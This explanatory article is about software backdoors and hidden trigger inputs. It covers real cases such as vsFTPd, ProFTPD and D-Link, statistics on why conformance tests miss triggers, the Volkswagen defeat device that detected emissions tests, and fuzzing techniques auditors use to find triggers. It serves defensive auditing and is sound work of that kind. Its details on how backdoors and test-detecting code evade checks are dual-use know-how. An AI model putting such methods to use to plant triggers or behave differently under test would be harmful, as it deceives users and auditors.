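# Hidden trigger sequences in software: why tests miss planted backdoors and how auditors look for them

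## What a hidden trigger is and what an audit has to decide

A backdoor is a function that someone deliberately hides in a program. It gives undue access or causes harm when a particular input arrives. The trigger is the input, or the property of an input, that activates the backdoor, and the payload is what the program then does. Until the trigger arrives, the program behaves normally, so it can pass every test that doesn't contain the trigger. This makes backdoors hard to find for auditors, who check software before others rely on it.

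A small, well-documented example is the backdoor planted in vsFTPd, a file server for Unix systems. People log in to it over a network with a username and password to transfer files. In July 2011 its author, Chris Evans, announced that someone had broken into the project's download site and replaced the latest version with an altered copy. When a username contained the two characters ":)", the altered server opened a shell, which is a program that runs whatever commands a user types. *ROSA*, a 2025 paper by Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues on finding backdoors automatically, lists it as a root shell, meaning that the commands ran with unlimited rights over the machine. The smiley was the trigger, the code that opened the shell was the payload, and root access for a stranger was the undue privilege.

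The attacker made little effort to hide any of this. According to Help Net Security's *Backdoor in the latest version of vsftpd*, Evans noted in the announcement that the code was not obfuscated and had no way to tell the attacker who had installed it. The altered archive also failed a cryptographic signature check, which tests whether a file is the one its author signed. In *vsftpd in the news*, Shnurapet reported the failed check to the developers of the Fedora operating system and asked whether their packaging process verified signatures.

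It was harder to establish how long the copy had been in circulation. The public vulnerability record, which Debian's *CVE-2011-2523* reproduces, covers downloads from 30 June to 3 July 2011. But the security researcher HD Moore found a copy on a Namibian mirror site with a file date of 15 February, the day Evans had signed the genuine release, and concluded that the date was forged. Participants in a mailing-list thread archived by Openwall (2011) used other timestamps on the mirror to work out that the change came after 14:15 UTC on 30 June. In *vsftpd download backdoored*, Evans (2011) found it strange that an attacker who remembered to fake the date had left compiled files in the archive, which greatly changed its size.

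### Short strings in real programs

Seven months before, attackers had done much the same to ProFTPD, another file server. According to CERT-Renater's *ProFTPD Compromise Report* (2010), they got into the project's main distribution server on 28 November 2010 and replaced the source files of version 1.3.3c. The altered version then spread to the mirror sites, which copied their files from that server. Daniel Austin noticed the change, and word reached the project on 1 December. The project's team believed that the attackers had got in through a flaw in ProFTPD itself. Goodin (2010) reported in *ProFTPD backdoored for 3 days* that the project had already fixed this flaw but had not patched its own machine. The trigger was the ordinary HELP command followed by a made-up word, and anyone who sent it could run commands as root without logging in. Rapid7's *CVE-2010-20103* (2025) shows that the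 formal vulnerability record appeared only in August 2025.

Both of these attacks came from outside the project. In router firmware, the built-in software that runs the device, the backdoor often comes with the product. In October 2013 the researcher Craig Heffner took apart the firmware of a D-Link home router and found that its web server skipped the password check for any request carrying one fixed 30-character string in the field where a browser normally identifies itself. CERT Coordination Center's *D-Link routers authenticate administrative access using specific User-Agent string* (2013) lists eight affected D-Link models and three probably affected models from another brand, Planex. D-Link released patches on 28 November, about seven weeks after Heffner's discovery. iTnews' *Backdoor found in D-Link routers* reported that the backdoor had been known since 2010.

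Triggers of this sort are common. *Backdoors*, a 2018 paper by Thomas and Francillon that tries to formalize the subject, analyzes eleven real backdoors in routers, cameras, video recorders and a storage device. In nine of them, the trigger includes a fixed word, password or packet marker. One router, for example, starts a root login service when it receives seven particular characters. The other two cases are cruder: a cookie value set to 1, and a script that runs commands for anyone who sends them. These are only the backdoors that somebody found, and Thomas and Francillon note that few samples of more complex ones exist. The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, whose trigger needs a secret cryptographic key, shows that not all triggers are this simple.

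### The parts of a backdoor

Thomas and Francillon argue that every backdoor has four parts and needs all of them to work. The *input source* is where the trigger comes from, such as a network connection or the system clock. The *trigger* is a check that comes out true or false. Once the trigger is satisfied, the *payload* moves the program into the *privileged state*. In that state, the attacker has access or information they should not have.

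The division is useful because an auditor who overlooks a single part can miss the backdoor. One Tenda router had a backdoor in its web server, but the trigger arrived on a different network port from the one used for web pages. A tester who sent requests only to the web port would never have reached it. On a Q-See video recorder, certain hard-coded passwords opened a control panel with more rights than the legitimate administrator had, so a check for ordinary administrator access would have missed it. The payload can also be very small. In the D-Link case, the program just treats the user as logged in when the string matches, whereas vsFTPd contained extra code to open the shell.

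Thomas and Francillon define what it means to detect a backdoor by modeling a system as a finite state machine, a diagram of the states a system can be in and the conditions that move it from one to the next. Formally, the machine is a tuple (S, i, F, Σ, δ), where S is the set of states, i the starting state, F the set of final states, Σ the set of conditions, and δ the function that takes a state and a condition and gives the next state. They distinguish four versions of this machine: the one the developer designed, the one the program actually implements, the one the user expects, and the one an analyst has reconstructed by taking the program apart. A backdoor is present, wholly or in part, in the developer's version and the actual one, but absent from the user's.

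An analyst has detected a backdoor when the reconstructed state machine contains all the states and transitions of both trigger and payload, with a path into the trigger, a path from there to the payload, and a privileged state at the end. Seeing a root shell appear without knowing which input caused it is not enough, and neither is finding a suspicious string comparison without following where it leads. The analyst also has to show that the trigger and payload belonged to the developer's version, which is a question about intent.

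### Planted, accidental or forgotten

Thomas and Francillon distinguish cases by whether the code explicitly contains the path from trigger to payload. If it does, as with a hard-coded password that skips the normal login, they call the construct an intentional backdoor. Otherwise, the path runs through a bug, typically a buffer overflow. In a buffer overflow, a program copies input into too small a space and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which can let an attacker take control. A programmer might introduce such a bug by mistake or plant it deliberately. Thomas and Francillon call a planted bug a deniable backdoor.

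| Construct | Path from trigger to payload | In the developer's version? | In the actual program? | In the user's expectation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoor | Spelled out in the code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deniable backdoor | Through a bug | Impossible to tell | Yes | No |
| Accidental vulnerability | Through a bug | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary administrator access | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

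The two middle rows describe code that may be byte-for-byte identical. Thomas and Francillon accept that no technical test can tell them apart and that only circumstantial evidence remains. If a project keeps a change log, it can show when a suspect line was added and under whose name, as it did after a failed attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel in 2003. An analyst who has only binaries can compare successive versions and ask whether the change had a legitimate reason. Code that only raises privileges, and that normal operation never reaches, also suggests intent. Weighing this evidence takes human judgement, and the result falls short of proof.

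By Thomas and Francillon's criterion, none of the eleven real backdoors is deniable, and they conclude that the implementers should be held accountable. The D-Link case suggests that this goes a little too far, because explicit code can show that somebody meant the program to behave this way without showing who or why. The secret string, read backwards, contains the words "joel backdoor", so the check was clearly deliberate, but its purpose is still uncertain. Heffner guessed, as Krebs on Security reported, that other programs on the router needed to change its settings automatically, and that the developers wanted a way round a password that the owner could change. According to Schneier on Security's *D-Link Router Backdoor* (2013), it was probably there for debugging. It was also unclear who had added it, since a third company, Alpha Networks, may have made the routers for both D-Link and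 Planex, and the CERT Coordination Center could not say where in the supply chain the code came from.

Forgotten development accounts raise the same problem. In July 2025 Cisco disclosed that its Unified Communications Manager, a telephone system for businesses, had a root account with a fixed password that customers could neither change nor delete. NIST's *CVE-2025-20309* (2025) attributes this to credentials reserved for use during development. By that description, somebody created the account deliberately, but not to get into customers' machines. Kokkonis and colleagues call such a leftover an "unintentional" backdoor, while Thomas and Francillon's technical criterion would count it as intentional. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses that largely avoids the problem by having several entries. Its entry on trapdoors defines them only by behaviour,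 as hidden code that responds to a special input and lets the user past the normal security checks. Its entry on embedded malicious code also refers to a developer's intent to subvert the product.

The distinction matters less to the machine's owner than to someone assigning blame. One of MITRE's examples is a device with undocumented access features that its designer meant to use only for failure analysis. Attackers who extract and study the code can find and use those features. An auditor therefore has good reason to report the access first and treat the motive as a separate finding with its own evidence.

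### The vocabulary of testing

A program receives all its input, whether a login name, a picture or a network packet, as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The vsFTPd trigger is two bytes, 58 followed by 41. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs.

A conformance test gives the program a chosen input and checks that the output is what the specification requires. For a file server, one test might check that a correct password opens a session, and another that a wrong password does not. The altered vsFTPd could pass both if neither username contained a smiley. Coverage records which parts of the program ran on an input, usually as the jumps, or edges, between blocks of code. After those two tests, it would have shown that the code for opening the shell never ran.

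Fuzzing is automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer makes small random changes (mutations) to its inputs and keeps the changed inputs that reach code not reached before. The inputs it starts from or keeps are called seeds, and the small program that passes inputs to the code under test is called the harness. Fixed values that a program compares with part of its input, such as the D-Link string, are called magic bytes. They have long been an obstacle for fuzzers because random changes are very unlikely to produce a long one.

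A test that reaches the hidden code is of little use if the backdoor's behaviour goes unnoticed. The rule that decides whether a program's behaviour on a test counts as a failure is called the oracle, and the usual oracle in fuzzing is whether the program crashed. A competently written backdoor does not cause a crash, but it may still be detectable through system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. For example, a file server that starts a shell in the middle of a login is making unusual system calls.

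### Three questions for the auditor

An audit has to decide whether the program does what it should, whether it does anything else, and how hard anyone has looked. Conformance tests address the first question, using a specification that lists what to check. No comparable document lists what a program must not contain. A working trigger is enough to show extra behaviour, provided someone confirms that the program should not grant the access. Kokkonis and colleagues re-examined one router backdoor from the earlier literature and found that it was a false alarm because the hard-coded credentials were harmless.

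Finding no backdoor is strong evidence only if the search was thorough. "No backdoor found" could mean that someone read the login code for an afternoon, or that a fuzzer ran for weeks with an oracle able to recognise a shell. Readers cannot tell which unless the audit report describes the inputs, the coverage and the oracle.

What the auditor has to work with limits all three answers. With source code, an auditor can read the conditions that guard each branch and build a version that records its own coverage. But the source describes the running program only if the binary was built from it, and the stray compiled files in the vsFTPd archive show that source and binaries can be distributed together without matching. With only a binary, an auditor can still examine the instructions without running them (static analysis) or watch the program as it runs (dynamic analysis). Heffner worked from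 firmware in this way. The work is slow, and Kokkonis and colleagues observe that such audits either require long, painstaking inspection by an expert or do not happen.

A change history provides evidence of when a function was added and who added it, which the source and binary cannot provide, but makers of proprietary firmware seldom share it. Some systems also include a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training instead of written code. The auditor may have the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training, but they contain no line that compares the input with a secret string.

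## Working out what conformance tests can rule out

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency behind many cryptographic standards, runs a validation programme that shows how people build conformance test suites. The oldest part of such a suite is the known answer, a fixed input paired with its correct output. *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST* reports that the agency verified hardware for the Data Encryption Standard, an early American cipher, with 291 fixed cases that together exercised every basic element of the cipher.

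If the test cases are a fixed list, a maker can build a device that gets only those cases right. NIST's predecessor was already worried about this in 1977 and added tests on pseudorandom data. *ACVP Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA) JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026) describes the current tests for hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint. Hash code works through a message in blocks of fixed size, so mistakes are likely where a message ends partway through a block. For boundary cases, the functional tests therefore use random messages that fill one block, several blocks or part of a block. In the Monte Carlo test, the code hashes a random value and then keeps hashing its own earlier outputs, 1,000 times for each of 100 reported results, so a single mistake makes every later output wrong.

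All of these test cases come from the specification, either directly or by random choice among the inputs it allows. An undocumented trigger isn't in the specification, so nobody writes a test for it. A random case can still contain the trigger by chance, and the probability of that can be calculated.

### The odds of guessing eight bytes

A parser is a program that reads a structured file and works out its parts. A parser might handle every file correctly unless eight bytes at a fixed position hold one particular value. Eight bytes can hold 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, different values. A tester who runs 10,000 random files a second for a year tests about 3.2 × 10¹¹ files.

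If each try has a chance p of containing the trigger, the chance that at least one of N independent tries contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. *COVERT* (2026), a paper on finding malicious circuits in off-the-shelf processors, uses a more general form in which p can differ from test to test. When p is tiny, the result is close to N times p. For the parser, that is about 2 in 100 million.

Extra computers barely help. A thousand machines running for the same year would raise the chance of finding the trigger to about 2 in 100,000, and a single machine would need around 40 million years to have a 50% chance. The length of the trigger matters far more. At the same speed, a tester can make as many tries in five days as there are four-byte values, and in under seven seconds as many as there are two-byte values. Random testing could therefore find a trigger as short as the vsFTPd smiley, if the tests reached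 the username field and someone noticed the shell. It would have no realistic chance of finding the 30-character D-Link string.

Even these figures are generous, because a real parser rejects most random files at the first malformed header, before they reach the comparison. The figures also apply only to a tester who sees nothing but outputs. Coverage-guided fuzzing uses feedback from inside the program, which can make the search far shorter.

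### What a year without failures proves

The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for bounding the failure rate after a clean test run. If N independent random tests produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most about 3/N. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in N tests is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time.

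After its year of testing, the parser's failure rate is at most about 1 in 100 billion by this rule. The bound is correct, since the true rate is 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹, but it applies only to files drawn the way the tester drew them. It doesn't help the parser's owner, because someone who planted the trigger would send the one file that activates it every time.

The bound is informative when real inputs come from the same source as the test inputs and nobody is choosing them to cause harm. An accidental fault that would affect one ordinary file in a million is very unlikely to go undetected through a year of such testing. If the test generator fills the eight bytes only with printable letters, a clean run gives no evidence about any other value, however large N becomes.

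### Covering every small combination

When there are too many possible inputs to test them all, testers can still cover every small combination of input values. Combinatorial testing, also called t-way testing, treats each input as a list of parameters. The tester chooses a set of inputs in which every combination of values of any t parameters appears at least once. Mathematicians call such a set a covering array of strength t.

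The method needs few tests because each one contains many combinations. A 128-bit input has 8,128 pairs of bits, and each pair can take four values. Eleven well-chosen inputs together contain all 32,512 resulting patterns.

Kitsos, Simos and colleagues (2015), in *Exciting FPGA cryptographic Trojans using combinatorial testing*, applied combinatorial testing to hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip. They argue that established correctness tests work poorly against Trojans because the model of the system doesn't include them. Their first experiment used a single Trojan in a circuit for the AES cipher. The Trojan activated when eight particular input bits were all ones.

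In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos (2016) varied the number of trigger bits, their positions and their patterns. An attacker who uses eight of 128 bits can choose from about 366 trillion combinations of positions and pattern. The researchers ran each test suite against simulated circuits and compared the outputs with those of a trusted AES implementation. For triggers of up to six bits, they also counted how many patterns the same number of random inputs would contain.

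| Bits in the trigger | Possible patterns | Tests in the covering suite | Patterns in equally many random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,512 | 11 | 94.92% |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 37 | 99.20% |
| 4 | 171 million | 112 | 99.92% |
| 5 | 8.5 billion | 252 | 99.96% |
| 6 | 347 billion | 720 | 99.998% |
| 7 | 12 trillion | 2,462 | Not counted |
| 8 | 366 trillion | 17,544 | Not counted |

A suite whose strength was at least the number of trigger bits always activated the Trojan, as is mathematically guaranteed. Smaller suites often activated it too. When the researchers tried eight different patterns on the same eight bits, the 252-test suite missed three and the 720-test suite caught all eight.

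Random tests did about as well. In four experiments with eight-bit triggers, 17,544 random inputs activated the Trojan between 62 and 82 times, while the covering suite activated it between 43 and 142 times. Voyiatzis and colleagues still prefer covering suites because these are freely available and guarantee full coverage. The guarantee matters for small suites but adds almost nothing for the largest. The chance that 17,544 random inputs all miss a given eight-bit pattern is 255/256 raised to the power 17,544, or about 1 in 10³⁰, so a random suite of that size would almost certainly contain all 366 trillion patterns.

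Most of the success therefore comes from assuming that the trigger reads only a few bits. Voyiatzis and colleagues defend this assumption for hardware, where a more complex trigger needs more circuitry and conventional design tools can reveal the extra logic. The assumption is much weaker for software, because a programmer can compare eight bytes in one line. A covering suite for the parser would need strength 64, and therefore at least 2⁶⁴ files, because each file holds only one value in the eight-byte field.

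Combinatorial testing suits triggers that depend on a few settings or short fields, such as an unusual option together with a certain file type. It can't reach triggers that depend on long magic bytes, the clock, or any other condition the tester hasn't listed as a parameter. Triggers spread over a sequence of events need a different kind of test. *COVERT* reports that its tests reached between about 60% and nearly 100% of such sequences, depending on the part of the processor.

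The payload also has to change the output that the test checks. The Trojans in the AES experiments did this by switching the circuit between encryption and decryption. A Trojan that left the output intact and leaked the key another way would have passed the comparison. When tests do fail, the pattern of failures can help locate the Trojan. In SBA Research's *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (2022), Kampel, Kitsos and Simos do this using only the tests and their results.

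### Validated code that hung on long messages

A trigger can also lie outside the range that the tests cover, and then no number of those tests will find it. An accidental bug in CoreCrypto, Apple's library of basic cryptographic functions, escaped testing this way. Mouha and Celi (2020), in *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, found that 11 of CoreCrypto's 12 hash functions went into an infinite loop on messages of about 4 gibibytes (GiB) or more. Every CoreCrypto library then validated under the American government's standard for cryptographic modules had the bug.

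The longest message in NIST's old test suite was 65,535 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. The shortest message that caused the loop was roughly half a million times longer. The fault came from code that treated every message's length as if it fit in 32 bits, which was true of every message in the suite.

Other hash code had similar problems. In *Finding Bugs in Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2017) tested 86 reference implementations from NIST's competition to choose the SHA-3 standard and found bugs in 41. These were competition entries, not validated products, but they had been open to public inspection for years. All the submitted implementations of BLAKE, one of the finalists, shared a bug that went unnoticed for seven years. It gave an attacker a simple way to alter a message without changing its hash.

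The tests Mouha and colleagues used didn't need known answers. One changed bits of the message and checked that the hash changed. Another changed bits beyond the end of the message and checked that the hash stayed the same. A third checked that the code handled a message correctly when it arrived in pieces. They also used combinatorial methods to cut the number of tests by several orders of magnitude without losing any ability to detect the faults. Such tests can cover inputs for which nobody has worked out the right output, although someone still has to choose the inputs.

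NIST responded to the CoreCrypto case with the Large Data Test. A file of several gibibytes is impractical to send, so the server sends a short pattern and the tested program repeats it to the required length. Code that can accept a message in pieces must take this one whole, because splitting it could avoid the fault.

The test is still optional. Celi gives the permitted sizes as 1, 2, 4 and 8 GiB, and the vendor declares which to test. The specification's example declaration lists only 1 and 2 GiB, which would not have exposed the CoreCrypto bug. An auditor who sees that a product passed should also ask which sizes, if any, the vendor declared.

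The new test works because every sufficiently long message set off the fault, so a tester only had to think of trying long messages. A planted trigger can be one particular long message, which a few large test messages would almost certainly miss.

### Software that detected the test

The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars checked whether the car was being tested. Regulators measure a car's exhaust on a dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The car follows a set speed profile, which is public so that any laboratory can repeat the test. Publishing the profile also lets a manufacturer program the engine controller to detect the test and behave differently during it. American regulators use the term "defeat device" for software or hardware that weakens emission controls in normal driving, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage.

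In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues examined the controller's firmware and documentation. The software tracked how far the car had travelled over time and compared this with the profiles of known emission tests. The controller stayed in its low-emission mode as long as the drive matched at least one profile. Once the drive matched none, the controller switched to a mode in which some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Later versions also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel. The documentation called the result of these checks the "customer-specific acoustic condition", a name that suggests engine noise.

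Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the controller, also created the defeat device and that Volkswagen enabled it. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X, which used a controller from the same Bosch family. Using a tool built to recognise the Volkswagen function, they identified potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 firmware images spanning eight years.

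The parser misbehaves on one value in 1.8 × 10¹⁹, whereas the cars misbehaved on nearly every ordinary drive and behaved well on a handful of laboratory cycles. Repeating those cycles a million times would have produced a million passes. The rule of three would then have given a very low upper bound on the failure rate, but only for driving on a dynamometer.

The obvious remedy was to test cars on the road. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. According to a University of Michigan article, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. Some of these models may still have been legal, because the manufacturers said that their defeat devices fell under legal exemptions, and some exemptions are valid. A road test can show that emissions are higher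 than in the laboratory, but not why. *Catching defeat devices* (2019), from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, proposes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emission control through vehicle tests alone.

Road testing is now part of European approval. Auto Express' *What are Euro 7 emissions standards* explains that the Real Driving Emissions procedure continues under Euro 7, the latest set of European rules. According to a summary by the European Parliament, these rules have applied to new types of cars and vans since 29 November 2026 and will extend to all new cars and vans a year later. Because the tests now resemble ordinary driving, software that raises emissions on most journeys is much harder to hide. A road test could still miss a defeat device that depends on a rare condition if that condition never occurs during the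 test.

American law also makes manufacturers disclose what their software does. They must give the regulator a list of every auxiliary emission control device, with its justification and the parameters it senses (ICCT, 2016). An inspector who finds an unlisted device then has evidence of a violation without having to prove the device's purpose. Few other kinds of software come with such a list.

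### Requiring similar behaviour on nearby inputs

Another response is to change what counts as correct. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "software doping" for hidden functions that a manufacturer includes to favour some party against the interest of the user or society. Its formal definitions leave out intent because intent is hard to establish. For example, an iPhone update that disabled phones after unauthorised repairs looked deliberate but turned out to be a glitch.

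Their definitions compare two runs of a program. The output of program S with parameter p on input i is written S(p)(i). In the simplest version, the program is *clean* if S(p)(i) = S(p′)(i) for every standard input i and every pair of parameters p and p′ that ought to be equivalent. A printer that accepts only its own maker's cartridges is not clean, because it treats two compatible cartridges differently when printing the same document.

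The Volkswagen software would pass this version. If the standard inputs are the ones used in the laboratory, the car behaves properly on all of them. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore add a measure of distance between inputs, d_In, and another between outputs, d_Out, together with two tolerances, κᵢ and κₒ. For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, the stricter condition is:

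if i is a standard input and d_In(i, i′) ≤ κᵢ, then d_Out(S(p)(i), S(p′)(i′)) ≤ κₒ.

They call such a program *robustly clean*. The second input, i′, can be nonstandard as long as it is close to a standard one, and the two outputs must then be close as well.

A toy engine illustrates this. Its throttle runs from 0 to 2, but the laboratory tests only values up to 1. In the honest program, emissions are always half the throttle value. In the doped program, they are the same up to 1, but above that they are half the square of the throttle value. When the throttle goes from 0.5, which the laboratory tests, to 2, which it doesn't, the honest program's emissions rise by 0.75, from 0.25 to 1. The doped program's rise by 1.75, from 0.25 to 2. With an input tolerance of 2 and an output tolerance of 1, the honest program is robustly clean and the doped one isn't. A further version of the definition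 replaces the fixed output tolerance with a function of the distance between the inputs, so that a small change in the input can justify only a small change in the output.

Somebody still has to choose the distances and tolerances, which D'Argenio and colleagues treat as part of a contract that the software must meet. The choice involves judgement because some sudden changes are legitimate. For example, a battery should be allowed to refuse a charger that delivers a dangerously high current. If the tolerances are too tight, safety features like this count as doping, and if they are too loose, doped programs pass.

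The definition can also cover the eight-byte parser. A file with the trigger differs from a harmless file in at most eight bytes, so under a contract that counts such files as close, the parser would be doped if its outputs on them were far enough apart. Writing that contract would not require knowing the trigger. But checking it by running random pairs of files would mean searching the same 2⁶⁴ values as before. D'Argenio and colleagues instead use formal verification, which analyzes all of a program's possible runs mathematically. One of their methods joins two copies of the program and proves that their outputs stay close enough. They demonstrate it on examples far smaller than a real engine controller.

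## Searching for unknown triggers with coverage-guided fuzzing

Random testing has almost no chance of guessing all eight trigger bytes at once. A coverage-guided fuzzer can succeed because coverage can reveal when each byte is right, so the fuzzer can easily guess them one at a time. The parser's output doesn't reveal this, since a file with seven of the eight bytes in place produces the same result as a file with none.

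AFL++ is a free, community-maintained fuzzer based on American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which, according to Fioraldi (2019), had received no updates since November 2017. Kokkonis and colleagues used AFL++ as the search engine for their backdoor detector, which found all 17 backdoors in their benchmark.

### The loop inside AFL++

The auditor first compiles the program with a compiler that inserts a few extra instructions at each branch point, a step called instrumentation. AFL++'s *Technical Details* describes how these instructions work in the original AFL design. Each block of code has a random number, fixed at compile time. When the program enters a block, the instructions combine its number with the previous block's number and use the result as a position in a 64-kilobyte table, the edge map. They then add one to the byte at that position. Before combining the two numbers, they shift the previous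 block's number by one bit, so that a jump from A to B and a jump from B to A are counted at different positions.

Two edges can be assigned the same position in the coverage map by chance. These collisions affect about 7% of edges in a program with 10,000 branches and about 30% in one with 50,000. A collision could make the fuzzer discard the first input that reaches a hidden block, because an unrelated edge has already marked that position. AFL++'s *best practices* describes the current default instrumentation as non-colliding, which removes this problem.

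Next, the fuzzer takes a seed from its queue and mutates it. The original AFL started with systematic changes, such as flipping each bit in turn, adding or subtracting small numbers, and inserting values that often cause errors, such as 0 or the largest possible integer. It then made several random changes at once and joined pieces of two seeds.

The fuzzer runs the program on each mutated input and compares the edge map with a record of everything seen so far. If the input reached a new edge, it joins the queue as a seed. For example, if one run goes through blocks A, B, C, D and E in order and a later one goes through A, B, C, A and E, the fuzzer keeps the later input because the jumps from C to A and from A to E are new. It also keeps an input if the number of times an edge ran falls in a range not yet seen for that edge (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on). A block that runs twice instead of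 once therefore counts as new, but a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not.

Then the loop repeats, with the new seeds as further starting points. For most programs the queue grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 entries.

The documentation also reports a test on GNU patch, a tool that applies recorded changes to text files. The starting file reached 163 edges. Over a comparable number of cycles, blind fuzzing raised this to 265 and AFL's feedback raised it to 2,597.

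In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Michal Zalewski, who wrote AFL, gave the fuzzer a program that reads JPEG pictures and a text file containing only the word "hello". He gave it no information about the JPEG format. The program rejected the file. When a mutation happened to set the first byte to the value that begins every JPEG, the program still rejected the file but took a slightly different path through its code, so AFL kept the input. A mutation of that input then set the second byte correctly. After about six hours on an eight-core machine and several hundred million runs, the fuzzer produced a valid picture, a blank grey image 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall.

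### Comparisons that need several bytes at once

The demonstration worked because the JPEG program checked the first byte separately from the second. Zalewski pointed out that AFL would fail on a program that compared a whole 14-character password in one step and thought a quick, reliable solution was probably years away.

Such a comparison has only two outcomes, match and no match, so it has two edges. An input with 13 correct characters takes the same edge as an input with none, so the fuzzer discards it. Many backdoor triggers, including the D-Link string, rely on this kind of comparison.

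One remedy, called laf-intel after its inventor's nickname, replaces one long comparison with a chain of short ones when the program is compiled. In Fioraldi's four-byte example, the program checks the first byte, checks the second only if the first is right, and so on. The program behaves as before, but each correct byte now has its own edge. According to AFL++'s *laf-intel instrumentation*, the technique splits 64-, 32- and 16-bit comparisons into single bytes and also rewrites the standard functions for comparing strings. It is off by default, so an auditor looking for triggers has to switch it on.

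Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2019), in *REDQUEEN*, took a different approach, which leaves the comparison whole and reads the answer out of it. They observed that programs often compare input bytes almost unchanged, so a value seen in a comparison can usually be found in the input too. In their example, a program checks whether its input starts with "MAGICHDR", and the fuzzer has the seed "TestSeedInput". REDQUEEN then works as follows:

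1. It runs the program once on the seed and records both sides of every comparison. One comparison has "TestSeed" on one side and "MAGICHDR" on the other.
2. It looks for "TestSeed" in the input and finds it at the start.
3. It replaces those eight bytes with "MAGICHDR" and runs the program on the result, "MAGICHDRInput".
4. If the new input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it. Otherwise the guess was wrong and has cost only one run.

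REDQUEEN also tries each value with its bytes reversed, because processors often store numbers that way. It tries values one higher and one lower in case the program tests for "greater than" instead of "equal to". Some values occur in many places in the input. The smallest valid image of one common Linux file system is 64 kilobytes, mostly zeros, so a single zero in a comparison could come from any of more than 60,000 positions. To narrow these down, REDQUEEN first replaces as much of the input as it can with random bytes without changing the program's path, then checks which position still matches.

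Aschermann and colleagues tested the tool on LAVA-M, a benchmark of programs in which researchers had planted 2,265 listed bugs. The tool found all but two of them and more than 300 unlisted ones. This is encouraging for auditors, although the planted bugs crash the program and a backdoor usually doesn't.

In the same paper, REDQUEEN reached the same coverage of a set of standard Unix tools between 2 and 200 times faster than laf-intel and another improved version of AFL. REDQUEEN also works on binaries. According to the guide to AFL++, which includes both techniques, matching is usually better if the program doesn't transform the input before comparing it. The guide recommends running several copies of the fuzzer in parallel, some with each technique.

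### The arithmetic for the eight-byte parser

Suppose the auditor has switched on comparison splitting, so that each correct byte of the parser's trigger opens a new edge. If the position of the eight bytes is known, the fuzzer needs at most 256 guesses to find the first byte. It saves the successful input and needs at most 256 more to find the second. Finding all eight takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses, or about a fifth of a second at 10,000 guesses a second. Without this feedback, the fuzzer would have to guess all eight bytes at once from 256⁸ combinations, which would take millions of years at the same rate.

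The same sum for the 30-character D-Link string gives at most 7,680 guesses.

An auditor looking for an unknown trigger doesn't know where in the input it is. Suppose the input is 1,000 bytes long, and each try changes one randomly chosen byte to a random value. The chance of picking the right position is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of picking the right value is 1 in 256, so about one try in 256,000 succeeds. Eight successes take about 2 million tries on average, or about 200 seconds at 10,000 tries per second.

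This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The seed must already get as far as the comparison. If the parser rejects the file earlier, no edge opens.
- Each try changes one byte. Real fuzzers often change several at once, which can spoil bytes that were already right.
- The fuzzer works only on its most advanced seed. If it divided its tries equally among 5,000 seeds, the 200 seconds would become about 12 days. AFL reduces this cost by giving priority to a small set of seeds that together cover every known edge, and the latest partial match would be one of them.
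- The program runs 10,000 times a second. In experiments by Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, average speeds ranged from about 7,000 runs a second for zlib, a compression library, to about 19 for libxml2, which reads XML documents. At 19 runs a second, 2 million tries take about 30 hours.

Even 12 days is practical for an audit. REDQUEEN's matching can be much faster, since it needs only a few tries once a seed reaches the comparison.

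### Choosing the build, the seeds and the harness

An instrumented build made from source code runs fast and produces a line-by-line coverage report. With only a binary, AFL++ runs the program in QEMU, an emulator that imitates the processor and records each jump as it happens. This is slower and takes more preparation. Airbus Seclab's *Advanced binary fuzzing using AFL++-QEMU and libprotobuf* says that a good binary fuzzing campaign always starts with reverse engineering, which means taking the program apart to find out which functions to test, and that most of this work is still manual.

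Testers can recover some of the lost speed. When Airbus Seclab fuzzed a small example program that reads security certificates, keeping one process running instead of starting a new one for each input made fuzzing more than 10 times faster. Feeding inputs directly into memory then doubled the speed, to about 25,600 runs a second. The testers caution that real targets may gain less.

Auditors have reason to test the binary because users run it and the source may not match it. When both are available, a sensible compromise is to fuzz a build made from the source, then replay the saved inputs on the shipped binary. Source builds for fuzzing also tend to use a special compiler setting to leave out code that blocks the fuzzer's progress, such as checksum tests. An auditor should read all the code this setting affects, because the fuzzer never tests the shipped version of that code.

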